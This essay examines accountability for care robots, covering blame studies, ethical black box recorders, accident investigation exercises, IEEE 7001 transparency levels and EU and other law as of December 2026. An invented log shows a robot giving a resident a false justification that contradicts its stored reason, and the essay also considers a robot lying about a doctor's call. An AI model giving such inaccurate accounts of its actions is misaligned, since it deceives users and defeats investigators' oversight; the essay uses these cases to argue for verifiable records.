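The manager is probably asleep when the robot opens the door at nine in the evening, and an explanation at breakfast would do little to comfort a frightened woman that night. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *IEEE P7001* that a care robot's user should be able to ask why it did something and what it would do if she forgot her medicine. The answers would help her predict its behaviour. This argument doesn't require the robot to be responsible for anything, just as a lift's "doors closing"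 announcement is useful without the lift being responsible.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* goes much further and argues that future military robots could deserve blame. It builds on Malle's work on social robots. Human behaviour is too varied for fixed rules, so a robot that deals well with people must learn from experience, including moral criticism. Such a robot would need what the essay calls "machine guilt", a state that represents that the robot did wrong and how badly, and makes it revise its later choices. The state wouldn't have to be unpleasant. The essay accepts that such robots are a long way off and that their moral abilities would cover only the job they were trained for.

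If the care robot had machine guilt, it might give privacy more weight after the resident scolded it, which would help her more than an apology. But it would adjust most to the people who complained most, and it would still wake a resident who was too ill or timid to complain. In the essay, the robot responds to criticism from "relevant personnel". Somebody in a care home has to decide whether residents count as relevant and how much one complaint should change the robot's behavior, and that person is answerable for how the robot learns.

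Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported in October 2026. Legal personhood needn't have that effect. Coeckelbergh notes that some organisations are legal persons, and people can still trace their responsibility to human beings. But the worry is reasonable if a court could hold a robot liable in place of its manufacturer, because a robot has no money to pay damages.

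### Where people put the blame

People hold robots partly accountable. The Gradient describes a 2012 experiment in which the robot Robovie judged a game. Players had to find seven items, and every player found more than seven, but the robot insisted that they had found only five. Hidden experimenters controlled the robot, though 71% of players thought it was operating entirely on its own. Afterwards, 65% held it accountable to some degree. Nobody held a vending machine accountable at all, while most people held a human fully accountable. These figures don't show whether players who blamed the robot blamed its makers less.

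How autonomous a robot seems can affect its share of the blame. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, summarise research by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a robot about as much as environmental factors when it was described as non-autonomous, and almost as much as a human when it was described as autonomous. But they also cite a study in which people gave more responsibility to human, computer or robot partners that seemed to have less agency.

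If Furlough's pattern holds, a robot's wording could shield people from blame. "I decided that your safety came first" makes the robot sound autonomous, whereas "The manager set me to put medicine first" names a human who can change the setting. Chen and Xie found that people judged a robot's act differently once the story mentioned its programmers, which also suggests that naming humans matters. Neither study tested a robot defending itself, though. A direct test would give the two sentences to different groups and ask each group to rate the robot, the manager and the manufacturer.

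Stedtler and Leventi also report that people prefer a robot that blames itself after a mistake to one that blames them or the team. This preference strengthens the objection Kureha describes, that robots' apologies can lead people to attribute responsibility wrongly.

People can also blame whichever human is nearest, such as the carer on the night shift. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for accidents that they didn't fully control. Stedtler and Leventi add that people may expect members of already disadvantaged groups to correct a robot's errors, and blame them disproportionately if they don't. They present this as a risk that needs research. In a care home, for example, the manager might ask why a female carer hadn't calmed the resident down without asking why the robot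 was in the room.

### An event recorder for robots

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. Each entry has a date and time, and can contain motor positions, battery level, sensor readings, camera stills, sound clips, people's commands, the robot's replies, and a code for each decision with the reason for it. The draft suggests saving motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds, camera stills every ten seconds or less often, and commands and replies whenever they occur.

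This invented log covers the care robot's visit:

| Time | Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 20:59:50 | Battery | 8% |
| 20:59:54 | Microphone | A knock, then silence |
| 20:59:56 | Decision and reason | Enter room: "battery low, finish round early" |
| 20:59:58 | Motor | Arm pushes the door handle |
| 21:00:20 | Spoken input | "What are you doing in here?" |
| 21:00:22 | Spoken reply | "A missed dose could harm your heart." |

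The reply contradicts the reason the software stored 26 seconds earlier, before anyone had complained. An investigator with only the resident's memory of the conversation would have had no grounds to doubt the robot.

However, the stored reason also comes from the robot's software, and if a language model wrote it, it may be no more faithful than the spoken one. In that case, the investigator would get better evidence by comparing the robot's behavior across nights. For example, over two weeks in which a dose was due every night, the robot might have gone in on all six nights when its battery was low but waited outside on all eight when it was full. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that the recorder also store the internal state of the robot's "ethical governor", the component that checks actions against ethical rules. For a planner like Kasenberg's, this could include the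 weights and the violations it counted for each option, so that an investigator could redo the sum.

The log's value depends on what the manufacturer decides to record. The draft standard by Winfield and colleagues requires the name and contact details of a responsible person, so an investigator would have someone to call. But it makes almost everything about the robot's behaviour optional, including its replies, decisions and reasons. A recorder could therefore meet the draft standard without storing enough to settle what happened at the door.

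Storage is limited too, and new entries overwrite the oldest. At the suggested rates of one sensor entry every two seconds and one camera entry every ten, a day produces 43,200 sensor entries and 8,640 camera entries. If the recorder holds only one day, the record of Saturday night will be gone when a resident complains on Monday about what happened that night. The recorder would also save a picture of her bedroom every ten seconds, which intrudes on her privacy even though the device is meant to protect her.

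### How an investigator would use it

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented accident. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen and her robot fails to raise the alarm. Investigators interview Rose, her neighbour, a paramedic and her cleaner, then read the log. The robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the sensors in her home. It had asked aloud for help, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem. Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's own sensors.

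The investigators then chart the causes and test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. They conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall but failed in one of its main safety functions. The cleaner had used the disinfectant because the retirement complex required it. The investigators learned this by asking about her routine, and no sensor log would have recorded it. Someone looking for a culprit might have blamed her without learning of the requirement.

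Winfield's team has also staged accidents with volunteers. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which the robot was a powered suit that helps its wearer lift boxes. The wearer, "Paul", got into a scuffle with a co-worker, who fell and accused Paul of pushing him. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms at the time. But a fault had stopped the recorder from storing data from the muscle sensors, so the investigators couldn't be confident that Paul was innocent.

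Later a box fell on Paul while he was working alone. He reported that the suit had stopped responding, but his manager thought he had been too upset to control it. Every reading in the log had dropped to zero at that moment, which showed that the suit had lost power and supported Paul's account. The investigators still criticised Paul for working without a supervisor. The suit doesn't talk, so this exercise tested the recorder only against what people said. Nobody has yet reported a similar trial that tests a recorder against a robot's justification.

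Aviation keeps this kind of investigation separate from blame so that witnesses speak openly. Investigators may use what they collect after a major accident only to improve safety, and no one may use it to support punishment or legal claims. If care homes adopted the same rule, the resident might learn how the home would prevent another visit but not who had wronged her. To find that out, she would need a second inquiry with its own access to the log.

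### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE that grades how transparent an autonomous system is. Winfield and colleagues describe the draft version, P7001, which has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. These are the levels for robots on two of the scales:

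| Level | What users get | What accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation of the same information | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that also covers high-level decisions |
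| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log as well |

Each level for investigators builds on the one before, but a designer can choose among the levels for users. A robot complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group, so a printed manual is enough. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a robot complies, and want a separate result for each group. The talking teddy bear they use as an example reaches level 2 on both scales in the table. It can hold a conversation with a child, but it can't explain what it just did, and its log doesn't include its decisions.

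The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information that is honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour. An invented reason about the resident's heart would not count, even if it reassured her. But the manager can't tell whether an answer is honest just by checking that the "why" function works. She needs to compare the answer with the reasons in the investigators' log. If she buys a robot with level 3 for users and only level 2 for investigators, the residents will hear explanations that are very hard to verify. A care robot that justifies itself should reach at least level 4 for investigators.

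### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For the care robot, the manufacturer is the provider and the home is the deployer. The Act does not give people a general right to ask a robot why it did something.

| Provision | Applies from | Who bears the duty | Whether it covers the care robot |
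|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Provider and deployer | Yes, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Article 50(1), notice that one is dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Provider | Yes, unless this is obvious |
| Article 50(3), notice of emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Deployer | Only if it infers emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices |
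| Article 86, explanation of a decision | 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules behind it apply from 2 December 2027 | Deployer | Rarely |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies whether or not the distortion is intended, but only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

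The ban is much narrower than the philosophers' accounts of manipulation. If the robot invents a call from the doctor to get the resident to take a pill she needs, it deceives her but probably doesn't cause the harm the ban requires. The same lie would be much more likely to break the law if the robot used it to get her to hand over her savings.

Article 50 requires the provider to design the robot so that people learn they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists humanoid robots and companion devices among the examples covered. A spoken notice is the safer choice for the care robot because people can see that it is a machine but may not know whether a nurse is speaking through it, as in a Wizard-of-Oz study. Mondaq's *Not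 Delayed, Not Deferred* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission has also written guidelines on these duties. It approved their content on 20 July 2026, but they become applicable only after formal adoption in all languages (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). Companies have to comply with Article 50 in the meantime.

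A home that uses the robot to read residents' emotions must tell the residents. It generally may not read its carers' emotions, because Article 5 prohibits emotion recognition at work, with limited exceptions.

Article 86 comes closest to answerability. It entitles people to have the deployer explain, clearly and meaningfully, the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. But it covers only decisions based on certain high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as recruitment, management of workers, credit and education. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Delivering medicine to a bedroom isn't on the list, so the resident whose door the robot opened could not demand an explanation. A carer probably could if the home dismissed her based on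 the robot's assessment of her work.

Even the carer may have to wait, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. It left Article 86 unchanged, but the article has little practical use before then. Systems already on the market by that date mostly stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

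EU law is moving closer to requiring event recorders. The Omnibus requires the Commission to add AI requirements, by 2 August 2028, to the EU's rules on machinery, which would cover many robots. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's provisions on keeping logs and reporting serious incidents. They will apply to high-risk systems, such as safety components. Under the Omnibus, software that only assists users or adds convenience does not count as high-risk. The new rules may therefore require logs from a robot's collision-avoidance software but not from the software that explains why it came in.

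If the resident's daughter bought the robot for her mother's own flat, even fewer duties would apply. The version of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes. The manufacturer would still have to meet its own duties.

Outside Europe, rules on companion AI focus on disclosure and safety. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires the operator that makes a companion chatbot available to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a similar procedure and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. Neither law's definition of a companion depends on whether it has a body,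 so both could cover a robot that keeps up a relationship with its owner, though probably not one that only delivers pills.

China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft placed the duties on service providers and could cover a companion robot that talks in this way. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and could not imitate an elderly user's relatives. Under the draft, a provider could not have offered the resident a robot that spoke as her late husband. A company that sells such robots in China would need to check the final text.
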